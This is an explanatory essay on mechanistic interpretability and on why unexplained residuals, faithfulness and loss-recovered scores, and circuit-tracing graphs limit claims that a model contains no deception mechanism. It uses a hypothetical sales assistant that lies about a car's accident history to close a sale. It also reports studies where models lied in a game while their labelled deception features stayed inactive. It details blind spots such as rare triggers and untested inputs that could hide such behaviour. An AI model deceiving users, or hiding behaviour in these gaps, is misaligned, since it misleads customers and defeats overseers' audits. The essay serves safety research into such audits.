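# What unexplained residuals mean for claims that an AI model lacks a mechanism

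## The question and the mediation terms needed to state it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers search a trained model, most often a large language model, for parts that correspond to recognisable concepts or steps. They then alter those parts to check that the model's behaviour changes as expected. Their explanations are always incomplete, because some of the behaviour runs through parts of the model that nobody has identified. This gap matters most when a developer or an auditor wants to conclude that a model does *not* contain something, such as a mechanism for deceiving its users.

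The issue is now practical because developers use interpretability in safety assessments before release. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), the safety report published with that model, drew on mechanistic interpretability for the first time. The *Claude Opus 4.6 system card* (February 2026) again used such methods in its alignment assessment.

Suppose a used-car dealer uses a language model as a sales assistant. A customer asks whether a car has been in an accident, and the model answers no, although the vehicle history in its prompt lists one. The model could have made a mistake, or it could be misleading the customer to close the sale. A safety team inspects the concepts active inside the model while it answered. They find ones for cars, insurance and a reassuring tone, and report that no feature for deception drives this answer.

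That is a small example of an absence claim. The broader claim that matters for safety is that the model contains no mechanism for deception. A mechanism here means the parts of the computation that produce the behaviour on at least some inputs.

If the team had found a deception feature instead, it could have turned the feature down, watched the answer change, and stopped there. The finding would hold whatever the rest of the model was doing. A post on the forum LessWrong, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, makes a modest, correlational claim that can likewise be accepted without understanding the model's other features. In a model that Anthropic had released as a test case for deception, 43 features were more active when the model concealed something than when it confessed, even after a correction for testing many features at once.

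The absence claim has no such stopping point, because it also covers the parts of the model that nobody has explained. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which an analysis covers 30% of a model's computations and finds nothing deceptive, while the deceptive part is in the other 70%.

Something close to this happened in *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), which put 38 models into a game where lying about their assigned role was the easiest way to win. Every model lied at least once. In the model whose features were inspected during the game, most of the features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" stayed inactive while it lied. In a second model, turning down deception-related features did not stop the lies, although the same technique did stop the model from mentioning bananas. A team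 that relied on those labels would have reported no deception, whether the labels were wrong or the features missed the relevant computation. The study does not establish which explanation is correct, and it is preliminary, with between 2 and 30 trials per model.

### Activations, features and circuits

A language model works on text in small chunks called tokens. At every layer it holds a long list of numbers for each token, and these numbers are its activations. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the layers share one running list known as the residual stream. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds the output of two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each token separately. For layer ℓ,

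h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

Because components only add to the stream, whatever was in it before also travels on to later layers.

Single neurons often respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts, so researchers usually work with features instead. A feature is a direction or unit inside the model that researchers treat as representing one concept. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) calls the term "underdefined and used inconsistently in AI safety". Barez and colleagues say that a feature's activity should predict the concept, and that changing the feature should change behaviour associated with the concept.

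The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result for an activation x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε.

Each v is a feature's direction, each f is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. The last term, ε, is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the features do not reproduce. Training keeps the error small while holding most of the f's at zero. For Pythia-70M, a small open model, there were 64 times as many features as the activation has numbers. A person or another language model then labels each feature, usually after reading passages where the feature is active.

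A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose as the explanation for a behaviour. Marks and colleagues looked for the circuit that Pythia-70M uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. They tested candidates by setting everything outside the circuit to its average value and measuring how much of the model's performance remained, which is called faithfulness. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half of it. Some of those nodes were the error terms ε, so a small, faithful circuit can still contain parts that nobody can interpret.

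Researchers test whether a component matters by activation patching, which means replacing the component's activation with its value from another input and measuring the change in output. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) applies this to Gemma-2-27B, an open Google model. The model is given a list such as "Sydney, Canberra. Mumbai, New Delhi. Shanghai," and must continue it with the capital of the last city's country. The researchers replaced the activations of one small group of attention heads with those from a prompt about a different country. In one experiment, the other prompt was about telephone codes and never mentioned capitals, yet the model's top answer became the capital of the second country more than 40% of the time. Those heads evidently carry the country regardless of which fact about it the task requires.

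### Total, indirect and direct effects

Patching is a form of mediation analysis, the branch of causal inference that divides an effect among pathways. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), a review of the epidemiologist's work, uses smoking as an example. If quitting smoking changes the risk of a heart attack, what fraction of that change does not involve high blood pressure? Smoking is the exposure, the heart attack is the outcome, and blood pressure is a mediator, a variable on a path from one to the other. In 1992, Robins and Sander Greenland made the question precise by defining the direct effect as the change in the outcome when the exposure changes but the mediator keeps the value it would have had without that change. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) adopted this definition and defined indirect effects in a way that also works in nonlinear systems,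 where effects need not add.

The terms carry over to a language model as follows. The exposure is the choice between two inputs, a and a′, that differ in one respect. For the car dealer's assistant, a could be a prompt that promises a commission on the sale, and a′ the same prompt without the promise. The mediator M is a set of features, which take the values M(a) on one input and M(a′) on the other. The outcome Y is a score on the output, here the model's preference for "no accident" over "accident", with zero meaning no preference. Finally, Y(a, M(a′)) is the score when the model runs on a while the researchers hold the features at the values they had on a′. Then:

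- total effect = Y(a) − Y(a′)
- indirect effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))
- direct effect = Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′)

Three runs of the model are enough to calculate the mediation terms. Suppose the assistant scores 10 with the commission and 0 without it. The team then runs the prompt with the commission again, holds the features at their no-commission values, and gets a score of 2. The total effect is 10. Holding the features fixed removed 8 points, so the indirect effect, the part that runs through the features, is 8. The remaining 2 points are the direct effect, the part that bypasses the features. The proportion mediated is the indirect effect divided by the total effect, or 80%.

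With these definitions, the two parts always sum to the total because the middle run cancels. Pearl's indirect effect uses a different run, on a′ with the features held at their values from a. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) that the two versions differ by an interaction term, the part of an effect that appears only when the mediator and the other paths change together.

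Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied this framework to gender bias in language models, mainly versions of GPT-2. In their running example, the model read "The nurse said that" and gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. They then treated neurons and attention heads as mediators and measured how much of such effects each one carried. In the small version of GPT-2, on a set of sentences about pronouns and occupations, patching 10 attention heads matched the effect of patching all 144.

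The method is attractive here because researchers can run every case they need, which they cannot do with people. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, and patients take aspirin for them, which in turn affects the disease. To measure the drug's direct effect, researchers would have to treat each patient while holding aspirin at the dose that same patient would have taken untreated. Nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, so epidemiologists have to rely on assumptions. Vig and colleagues point out that a trained model avoids this problem because the same sentence can go through it under any intervention. The 8 and the 2 in the car example are therefore exact measurements for that pair of inputs, though they do not by themselves show what happens with other inputs.

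The 80% needs more careful interpretation than the numbers behind it because it depends on both the choice of a′ and the denominator. A different a′ would give a different total effect to divide up. The Gemma-2-27B study divides the drop in the model's preference by the original preference, so 100% means that patching brought the preference down to zero. The proportion mediated instead divides by the full difference between the two runs. The two measures agree in the car example only because Y(a′) is zero.

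The share can also fall below 0% or exceed 100%. Opposing pathways can cause this even without interaction. Pearl mentions a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis directly while also preventing some cases by preventing pregnancy, which itself raises the risk. If the features in the car example pushed the score up by 12 and everything else pushed it down by 2, the proportion mediated would be 120%. *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (2026), which computes the same kind of ratio for layers of a different type of network, resets values outside the range to the nearest end and counts them as signs of interaction. Resetting 120% to 100% would hide an unexplained pathway a fifth the size of the total effect.

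### What bypasses a layer, and what bypasses a component

The direct effect matters most for an absence claim because it measures what the identified features do not carry. Dobriban (2025), in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, writes a model's output as a function of the mediator and everything else. The direct effect passes through "everything else", which differs between the two common cases depending on how much of the model the researchers have decomposed.

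Suppose first that an SAE decomposes the whole residual stream after some layer, at every token. All later computation starts from that stream, so the score is some function G of it, and the stream is the sum of a feature part F (with the constant b included) and an error part ε. Holding the features at their a′ values gives

direct effect = G(F(a′) + ε(a)) − G(F(a′) + ε(a′)).

The two terms differ only in the error, ε. Nothing goes around the layer, so the direct effect is exactly what passes through ε, and it would be zero if ε were zero. Vig and colleagues note that the direct effect is likewise zero by definition when the mediator is all neurons at once. If the team in the car example had decomposed the stream this way, all of the missing 2 points would have passed through ε. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that ε is partly predictable from the activations.

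Now suppose the SAE covers only one component, such as the MLP in that layer. Holding its features at their a′ values leaves both the error and the rest of the stream at their a values. The direct effect now includes the attention heads in the same layer and everything that earlier layers wrote. Vaidyanathan and colleagues observe that every component in a transformer has such a bypass, since the residual stream carries information past it. Some of the effect remained even when Vig and colleagues patched every attention head at once. The heads carried most of the gender effect in all but the smallest GPT-2 model, and the rest went around them, possibly through the representations of the words themselves.

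To separate the two sources, the team does one more run, holding the MLP's entire output, including both features and error, at its a′ value. If the score is then 1.5, that much of the effect went around the MLP, and the error accounts for the other 0.5. A better SAE on the same MLP could recover at most that 0.5, and explaining the 1.5 requires looking at other parts of the model.

### Four quantities that go by the name of "residual"

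Researchers use "the residual" or "the unexplained part" for at least four different quantities, and a low value for one does not guarantee a low value for the others.

| Quantity | How researchers measure it | What a value of zero would still leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained variance | Squared reconstruction error as a share of the variance of the activations | Whether anyone can interpret the features |
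| Loss added by substitution | Increase in the model's prediction error when the features' reconstruction replaces the real activation | Behaviour too rare to affect the average |
| Direct effect on one behaviour | Change in a chosen score that remains when the features stay at their a′ values | Other behaviours and other pairs of inputs |
| Uninterpreted features | Number of features without a checked explanation, or the effect they carry | Whatever lies in the reconstruction error |

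Unexplained variance takes the least compute to measure and is the least directly tied to behaviour. An activation might consist of two independent numbers, with variances of 99 and 1, and a behaviour might depend only on the second. Features that rebuild the first number perfectly and ignore the second leave just 1% of the variance unexplained, yet none of the effect on the behaviour passes through them. Real models show a milder version of this gap. In the Pythia-70M study by Marks and colleagues, the errors accounted for between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations, but removing the residual stream errors from the circuits severely disrupted the model. Removing the errors in the MLPs and attention layers did less damage.

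The loss added by substitution comes closer, because it reflects whether the missing part matters for the model's predictions. But it is an average over ordinary text. If the features missed a behaviour that shows up on one token in a million, and the substitution added 5 units of loss on that token, the average would rise by 0.000005, which is too little for any published comparison of SAEs to detect. The direct effect avoids this dilution by measuring the behaviour in question, but it covers only the inputs that someone thought to test.

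The literature also uses "residual" in other senses that could be confused with these. The residual stream is the model's main channel, not something left over. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, use "SAE Additivity Residuals" for behaviour that only combinations of features explain.

Uninterpreted features are the easiest of the four to overlook, because they count as explained under the other three measures. An SAE feature contributes to the reconstruction whether or not anyone knows what it represents. *DECODE* (2026), a study of how automatic labelling goes wrong, notes that there are no correct answers to check a feature's explanation against, and that researchers typically inspect only about a hundred features by hand.

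In the car example, the indirect effect of 8 ran through all the features in M, but the claim that none of them is for deception covers only the features the team has read. Suppose the team repeats the third run, holding only those features at their a′ values, and the score is 5 instead of 2. The features it has read then carry half of the total effect. Another 3 points run through features that nobody has interpreted, and the last 2 bypass the features. Both "80% explained" and "50% explained" would be accurate, but only the 50% figure is limited to features the team has examined for deception.

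## The case that a high explained share supports an absence claim

The most direct response to an unexplained residual is to shrink it. Suppose the team in the car example keeps working until the features it has read account for 9.5 of the 10 points that the commission adds to the assistant's preference for "no accident". The other half point could still contain something deceptive. But unless it interacts with the other 9.5, removing it would leave a preference of 9.5, and the model would give the same answer.

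A mechanism that matters has to change what the model does. Its influence runs either through parts that someone has interpreted, and so could have noticed it in, or through the uninterpreted parts. If the uninterpreted parts carry only 5% of the effect, they cannot contain a mechanism responsible for half of it, unless a second uninterpreted mechanism cancels most of the first. This argument doesn't require a complete explanation, and it gets stronger as better tools shrink the uninterpreted share.

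This is a sound argument about the size of an effect on the inputs tested. It supports real absence claims only if published scores measure the share of the effect that runs through parts researchers have read, and most of them measure something else.

### What "90% explained" is a percentage of

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use the standard definition of normalized faithfulness:

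F = (circuit − empty) / (model − empty)

Each term is a score on the behaviour, such as how strongly the model prefers the correct verb form to the wrong one. "Model" is the score of the intact model. "Circuit" is the score when researchers switch off everything outside the circuit, and "empty" is the score when they switch off the circuit too. F is 100% when the circuit alone scores as well as the whole model.

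F depends heavily on how researchers switch parts off. Suppose the model scores 10 and the circuit scores 8. If researchers set the other parts to their average values, the empty model might have no preference either way and score 0, which makes F 80%. If they set those parts to zero instead, they might push the network into a state it never enters in normal use, where it scores −10. If the circuit still scores 8, F is 18/20, or 90%. If the empty model scored 6, F would be only 50%. Arora and colleagues use averages in their main tests, and warn that zeros can produce activations unlike those the model normally has.

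SAE research turns the loss added by substitution into a similar percentage, called loss recovered:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − loss of model) / (loss when empty − loss of model)

For an SAE on the residual stream, "empty" often means setting the entire stream to zero, which ruins the model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, called loss recovered the worst of the measures that make SAEs look better than they are. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied with an example in which the original model has a loss of 2, the SAE raises it to 3, and zeroing the stream raises it to 13. Loss recovered is then 1 − 1/11, or about 91%, although a rise from 2 to 3 is severe damage. With a less damaging baseline that has a loss of 7, the same SAE would score 80%.

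A high score may also reflect the method more than the model. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) note that SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights. They want researchers to test each finding against an explicit alternative. A faithfulness score of 90% would be easier to judge next to the same procedure's score on an untrained copy of the network.

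### Small increases in loss can be expensive

Bushnaq's main objection concerns the loss that the SAE adds, so changing the baseline would not answer it. A given increase in loss is much worse for a model that already predicts well. Bushnaq therefore proposed measuring the increase by the compute needed to train a model to the higher loss. By this estimate, inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into one layer typically left a model performing like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the original compute. The best result Bushnaq knew of was a tenth, for an OpenAI SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4.

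Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that every tenfold cut in training compute adds 0.2 to the loss. The model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 2.2 with the SAE and to 13 when the stream is zeroed. Loss recovered is 98%, yet the model with the SAE is only as good as one trained with 10% of the compute.

The worry for an absence claim is which abilities the model had gained from the missing compute. Bushnaq suggested that an SAE could capture only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, and still raise the loss by a small fraction of a unit. The problem may be worse in larger models. Bushnaq argued that destroying 95% of GPT-4's circuits might not change its outputs very much, because the remaining 5% could be enough for the most common predictions. Those would not include rarer behavior such as deceiving a customer about a car's history.

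The replies mostly accepted the objection. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who worked on the GPT-4 SAE, supported measuring the loss in terms of compute and called the zero baseline misleading. Gao also wanted SAEs to be judged by how well people can explain when each feature activates. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, pointed out that the right compute curve is hard to find and preferred to report the plain change in loss. Nanda guessed that SAEs could be useful despite a large compute penalty, and thought researchers should judge them by how much they help with other tasks. That is a reasonable defence of SAEs as tools, but whether an absence claim holds depends on what the SAE fails to capture.

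The compute figure does not directly measure missing mechanisms either. An SAE that slightly distorted every feature could have the same compute figure as one that reproduced most features perfectly and left out the rest, but only the second would omit whole mechanisms.

The remainder does not necessarily shrink as reconstruction improves. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a blog post about small-scale experiments, reports that SAEs on a model's middle layers can explain more of the variance as scale increases while preserving the model's behaviour less well. The variance of the activations also changes with scale, which inflates the explained-variance score.

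### How circuit tracing arrives at its scores

These measures all average over many inputs. An auditor who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer needs a score for that answer, and the best-known method for producing one comes from Anthropic. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

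The first step is to train transcoders, which are like SAEs except that they predict an MLP's output from its input. A per-layer transcoder covers one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. The largest cross-layer transcoders had an average reconstruction error of 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku, even though Haiku's had three times as many features.

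A *replacement model* is the original model with its MLPs swapped for a transcoder. Errors accumulate from layer to layer, and for an 18-layer model, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on only half of the test prompts, all of which the original had answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

To study a single prompt, the researchers then repair the replacement model by adding each reconstruction error back as a constant and fixing the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values from the original run. The repaired version reproduces the original model's output exactly, however bad the transcoder is, so the match alone is not evidence that the replacement model explains the original's computation.

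The result is a graph whose nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the possible outputs, and the errors. An error node influences other nodes but has no inputs, so any path traced backward ends when it reaches one.

To add up influence over every path, the researchers make a table A of how much each node contributes directly to each other node. They drop the signs and scale the numbers so that each node's inputs sum to 1. Multiplying A by itself gives the influence over two-step paths, A³ covers three steps, and so on. The total is

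B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. The row of B for an output lists how much every other node influences it, directly or through intermediaries.

This gives two scores. The *completeness score* is the average share of each node's direct input that comes from something other than an error, with more weight on nodes that matter more to the output. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt rather than to an error node. In a chain of three steps where every node gets 90% of its input from the previous one and 10% from errors, completeness is 90%, but the replacement score is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%.

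For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model continues with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report these scores:

| Transcoder (10 million features) | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two methods have almost the same completeness score but very different replacement scores. Path length probably explains most of the difference in replacement scores. On another prompt, the average path was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. Compounding 0.80 over 2.3 steps gives 0.60, and 0.78 over 3.7 steps gives 0.40, which is close to the replacement scores in the table.

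An absence claim has to rest on the replacement score. Suppose an unexplained computation early in the model causes it to mislead the customer, and well-understood features then produce the sentence. Those later features would all count toward completeness, but the replacement score would drop because the path to the output starts at an error node. In the "telephone" example, 39% of the influence on the output starts in error nodes, even with the better transcoder.

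Even this is the score for a graph that nobody reads in full. The researchers first prune it, keeping the most influential nodes and counting everything they remove as error. For a prompt that asks for the acronym of "International Advanced Security Group", completeness falls as follows:

| Share of influence kept when pruning | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
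| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The diagrams in the paper are smaller still. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain, because the diagrams omit parts that are necessary but "boring", such as features that indicate the prompt is a maths problem. Leaving these parts out makes sense if the goal is to explain how a model writes an acronym, but a team looking for deception has to check them as well.

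### What a perfect score would still miss

Suppose the scores reached 100%. There would still be several ways for a mechanism to escape notice.

Attention is probably the most important. The graph takes as given which earlier tokens the model attends to, and only traces what information moves from them. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph attributes the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but cannot explain why the model attended to it. They found many cases in which this made the graph "essentially useless". The car dealer's assistant could be one. If it said "no accident" because its attention heads did not attend to the accident entry in the vehicle history, the graph would treat that attention pattern as fixed for the prompt and would not explain it.

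Dropping the signs causes a different problem, because influences that cancel out still count toward the explained share. Suppose two features push a score by +50 and −50, and an error node adds 1. The final score of 1 comes entirely from the error, but the features account for 100 of the 101 units of influence, or 99%. A share of influence is therefore not a proportion mediated, and it cannot set an upper bound on the errors' effect.

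The graph also shows only active features by default. In Haiku, "can't answer" features are normally on, and features for familiar names switch them off. Explaining why the model made up an answer requires explaining why the "can't answer" features were off, but they do not appear in the graph.

Finally, the repaired replacement model can match the original's output while working differently inside. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models and compared the downstream effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in roughly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). But the squared difference was already about 0.4 times the size of the effect, and the gap grew considerably over later layers. Larger sets of features reconstructed the activations better, but they did slightly worse on the direction of the effects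 and clearly worse on their size.

Over 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first feature off. The graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses about mechanisms that are present, and Ameisen and colleagues mostly use them this way.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its main focus from fully decomposing models to work that can help with safety within about 18 months. If the residual is to keep shrinking, other methods will have to contribute.

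### Reading the model's own neurons

Bushnaq remarked in 2024 that anyone who wants perfect reconstruction can instead use the network's own units. Each MLP contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. These contributions sum exactly to the MLP's output. Researchers had moved to SAEs and transcoders because neurons seemed too hard to interpret, but in 2026 several groups argued that this had been a mistake.

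Arora and colleagues returned to subject-verb agreement, the task on which Marks and colleagues had needed far more neurons than SAE features. They built circuits from the neurons inside the MLP instead of the numbers it outputs, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also used a better method to pick the important neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger open model, about 200 neurons gave a nearly perfect score.

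Arora and colleagues also measured how much of the behaviour the rest of the model could produce without those neurons. This measure is called completeness too, but here a good score is close to zero. It is more useful for an absence claim than faithfulness is, because a circuit might reproduce 100% of a behaviour alone while the rest of the model still produces 60% of it by another route. They found that the rest of the model produced very little. However, the result covers simple template sentences, and they switched off only neurons, so the attention heads kept running.

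*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata at the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the broader case. It estimates from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata cautions that these figures depend on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one job.

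In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested related claims on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through a few of its many specialised sub-networks, or experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in those experts, the loss rose by only 2.9%. That suggests there is much less to interpret than the number of neurons implies. But Bushnaq's objection applies here too. On the invented curve above, a 2.9% rise from a loss of 2.0 would be equivalent to losing about half of the training compute.

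It is also unclear whether the task gets easier as models grow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest version to 21.5% in the largest. That would look like progress to a team reporting the share, but the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, so a team that had to read them would have twenty times as much work.

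Using neurons eliminates the reconstruction error in the MLPs, but not the error in attention. Much of what remains unexplained is then a problem with the descriptions. In the previous section's terms, unexplained activation becomes uninterpreted or badly interpreted features.

Tigges and colleagues measured part of this. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model predicted from the description alone how strongly the neuron would fire on each token. The researchers then switched the neuron off and substituted the predicted activations. In passages where the neuron fires strongly, this repaired 73% of the damage that substituting activations could repair. The 27% that the descriptions leave unexplained is also a residual, even though the neurons themselves reproduce the MLP perfectly.

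An accurate description can still omit what matters. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) supports the general case for neurons, reporting that in about 99% or more of sampled cases, a neuron did not add two unrelated concepts at once. But it also describes a neuron in a Llama model that adds the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking software John the Ripper and the authorship of the Gospel of John. An automated description, based on the text that activates the neuron, does not mention John. If a neuron contributed to deception in the same way, a search of such descriptions for "deception" would not find it.

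Better descriptions of activations should help support absence claims. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from those words. The description then has its own reconstruction error, which researchers can measure and reduce. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so even those with a low error would still need checking by other means.

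Neurons have also proved useful in audits. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used them to help find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. They also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge seem to hide it instead. In both cases they found things that were present, including some that a developer might otherwise have claimed were absent. These results don't show how often the same search would miss something that was there.

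Descriptions have the most trouble with rare cases. Tigges and colleagues report a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second role involving tornadoes. Someone who had read only the description "Colorado" would be right about almost every activation but wrong about the unusual ones. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used and proposes testing jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. If none of the test passages activate a neuron in one of its roles, its description will omit that role and the explained share will not fall.

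## The case for bounding the worst input instead of the average

Suppose the car dealer's assistant is honest about accidents unless a buyer mentions that no mechanic will inspect the car. If one conversation in ten thousand includes that remark, the explained share could average 99.9% even if the mechanism that produces the lie is entirely in the unexplained part.

Advocates of worst-case evidence think most of the mechanisms that matter for safety act only rarely. Ordinary testing would catch a model that deceived half its users, without any need for interpretability. A claim that a mechanism is absent is mainly useful for excluding behaviour too rare for such testing to find. These advocates therefore think researchers should ask how large the unexplained effect can get on any single input.

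### What an average can rule out

An average does exclude some mechanisms, and it is possible to calculate which. Let the outcome be the probability that the assistant says "no accident", between 0 and 1. For each input x, let u(x) be the unexplained effect, measured as the change in that probability that remains when the team holds the features it has read fixed. Let r be the mean of |u(x)|, ignoring signs, and let p be the share of inputs on which |u(x)| is at least t. Those inputs contribute at least p × t to the mean, and the others cannot contribute less than zero. So

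r ≥ p × t, which gives p ≤ r/t.

This is Markov's inequality, a standard result in probability. If r is 0.02 and t is 0.5, an unexplained mechanism could shift the answer by 0.5 or more on at most 4% of inputs. The average alone cannot give a tighter limit, because an effect of 0.5 on 4% of inputs and zero elsewhere has a mean of 0.02. Excluding a mechanism that shifts the answer by 0.5 or more on one input in a million would require r to be below 0.0000005. As with the explained share, this limit does not cover unexplained mechanisms that cancel each other out on the same input.

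Signed averages do not work here because opposite effects can cancel. Suppose an unexplained mechanism raises the probability of "no accident" by 0.5 on the 2% of inputs where the dealer owns the car, and lowers it by 0.5 on another 2% where a competitor does. The signed average is zero, although the mean absolute effect is 0.02. Faithfulness has the same weakness because it compares average scores, so a circuit's overconfidence on some prompts can offset its errors on others.

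The team also has to measure r, and a sample of 10,000 inputs would probably miss a mechanism that acts on one input in a million. If a mechanism acts on a share p of inputs, the chance that n random inputs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). That chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So if n random inputs show no large unexplained effect, the team can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n.

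| Rate to exclude, for effects of 0.5 or more | Mean absolute effect must be below | Clean samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.02 | 75 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0005 | 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0000005 | 3 million |

Counting large effects is therefore a better use of samples than averaging. Finding no large effects in 75 inputs rules out as much as knowing that the mean effect is exactly 0.02.

A model that lies in response to one query in a million may still lie too often. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* points out that people query language models billions of times a day. At a billion queries a day, that rate would mean a thousand lies daily.

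Both bounds apply only to the distribution that the test inputs came from. If no kind of input is more than K times as common in deployment as in testing, the limit on p grows by at most a factor of K. But no such K exists for inputs that the tests never included. If none of the test conversations mentioned a mechanic, the assistant could pass three million of them and still lie every time the subject came up. Wu and Hilton (2024) argue in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that rare outputs are worth studying partly because a change in the inputs can make them much more likely.

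### A circuit that leaves out the model's mistakes

Well-studied circuits can do much worse on individual inputs than their averages suggest. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) tested three of them on a million pairs of prompts each. In each pair, one prompt went through the circuit and the other supplied the replacement activations. For two of the circuits, the worst pairs were more than five standard deviations from the mean.

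*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) examined the inputs that the model gets wrong. Its main test was indirect object identification, or naming who receives something. In one prompt, Sara and Courtney go to the hospital, and then "Courtney gave a bone to" should continue with "Sara". GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts.

The researchers then ran a circuit of 26 attention heads that an earlier team had found by hand. They set the other heads to their average values (mean ablation) and left the MLPs running. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.956. It agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. There were only two names to choose from, so the circuit gave the correct answer on the other 84.8% of the model's errors. Anyone who used this circuit to predict GPT-2's behaviour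 would think the model more reliable than it is. Because errors were rare, the circuit still agreed with the model on nearly 99% of all prompts.

Under mean ablation, circuits found by automated methods reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the model's errors, even though the methods were designed to match its full output, mistakes included. On a task about documenting Python functions, however, one automated circuit reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers.

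One possible innocent explanation is that models are often nearly undecided when they make a mistake, so any small disturbance could flip the answer. To test this, Zhang and colleagues matched errors with correct answers on which the model had been about equally undecided. For the manual circuit, the gap between the two agreement rates fell only from 84.3 to 80.1 percentage points. Near-indecision explained much more of the gap in other cases. One automated circuit's gap fell from 46.4 to 21.6 points when the researchers took replacement activations from other prompts instead of averages. For Llama 3.1 8B on difficult science questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections reproduced 54.9% of the errors but only 46.7% of the matched correct answers, reversing the gap.

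Rarity explains only some of what circuits leave out, because they also miss some common behaviour that the averages hide. On the same science questions, Google's Gemma 2 2B was wrong on 38.4% of the examples used to find its circuit. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections matched 80.3% of the model's correct answers but only 54.4% of its errors.

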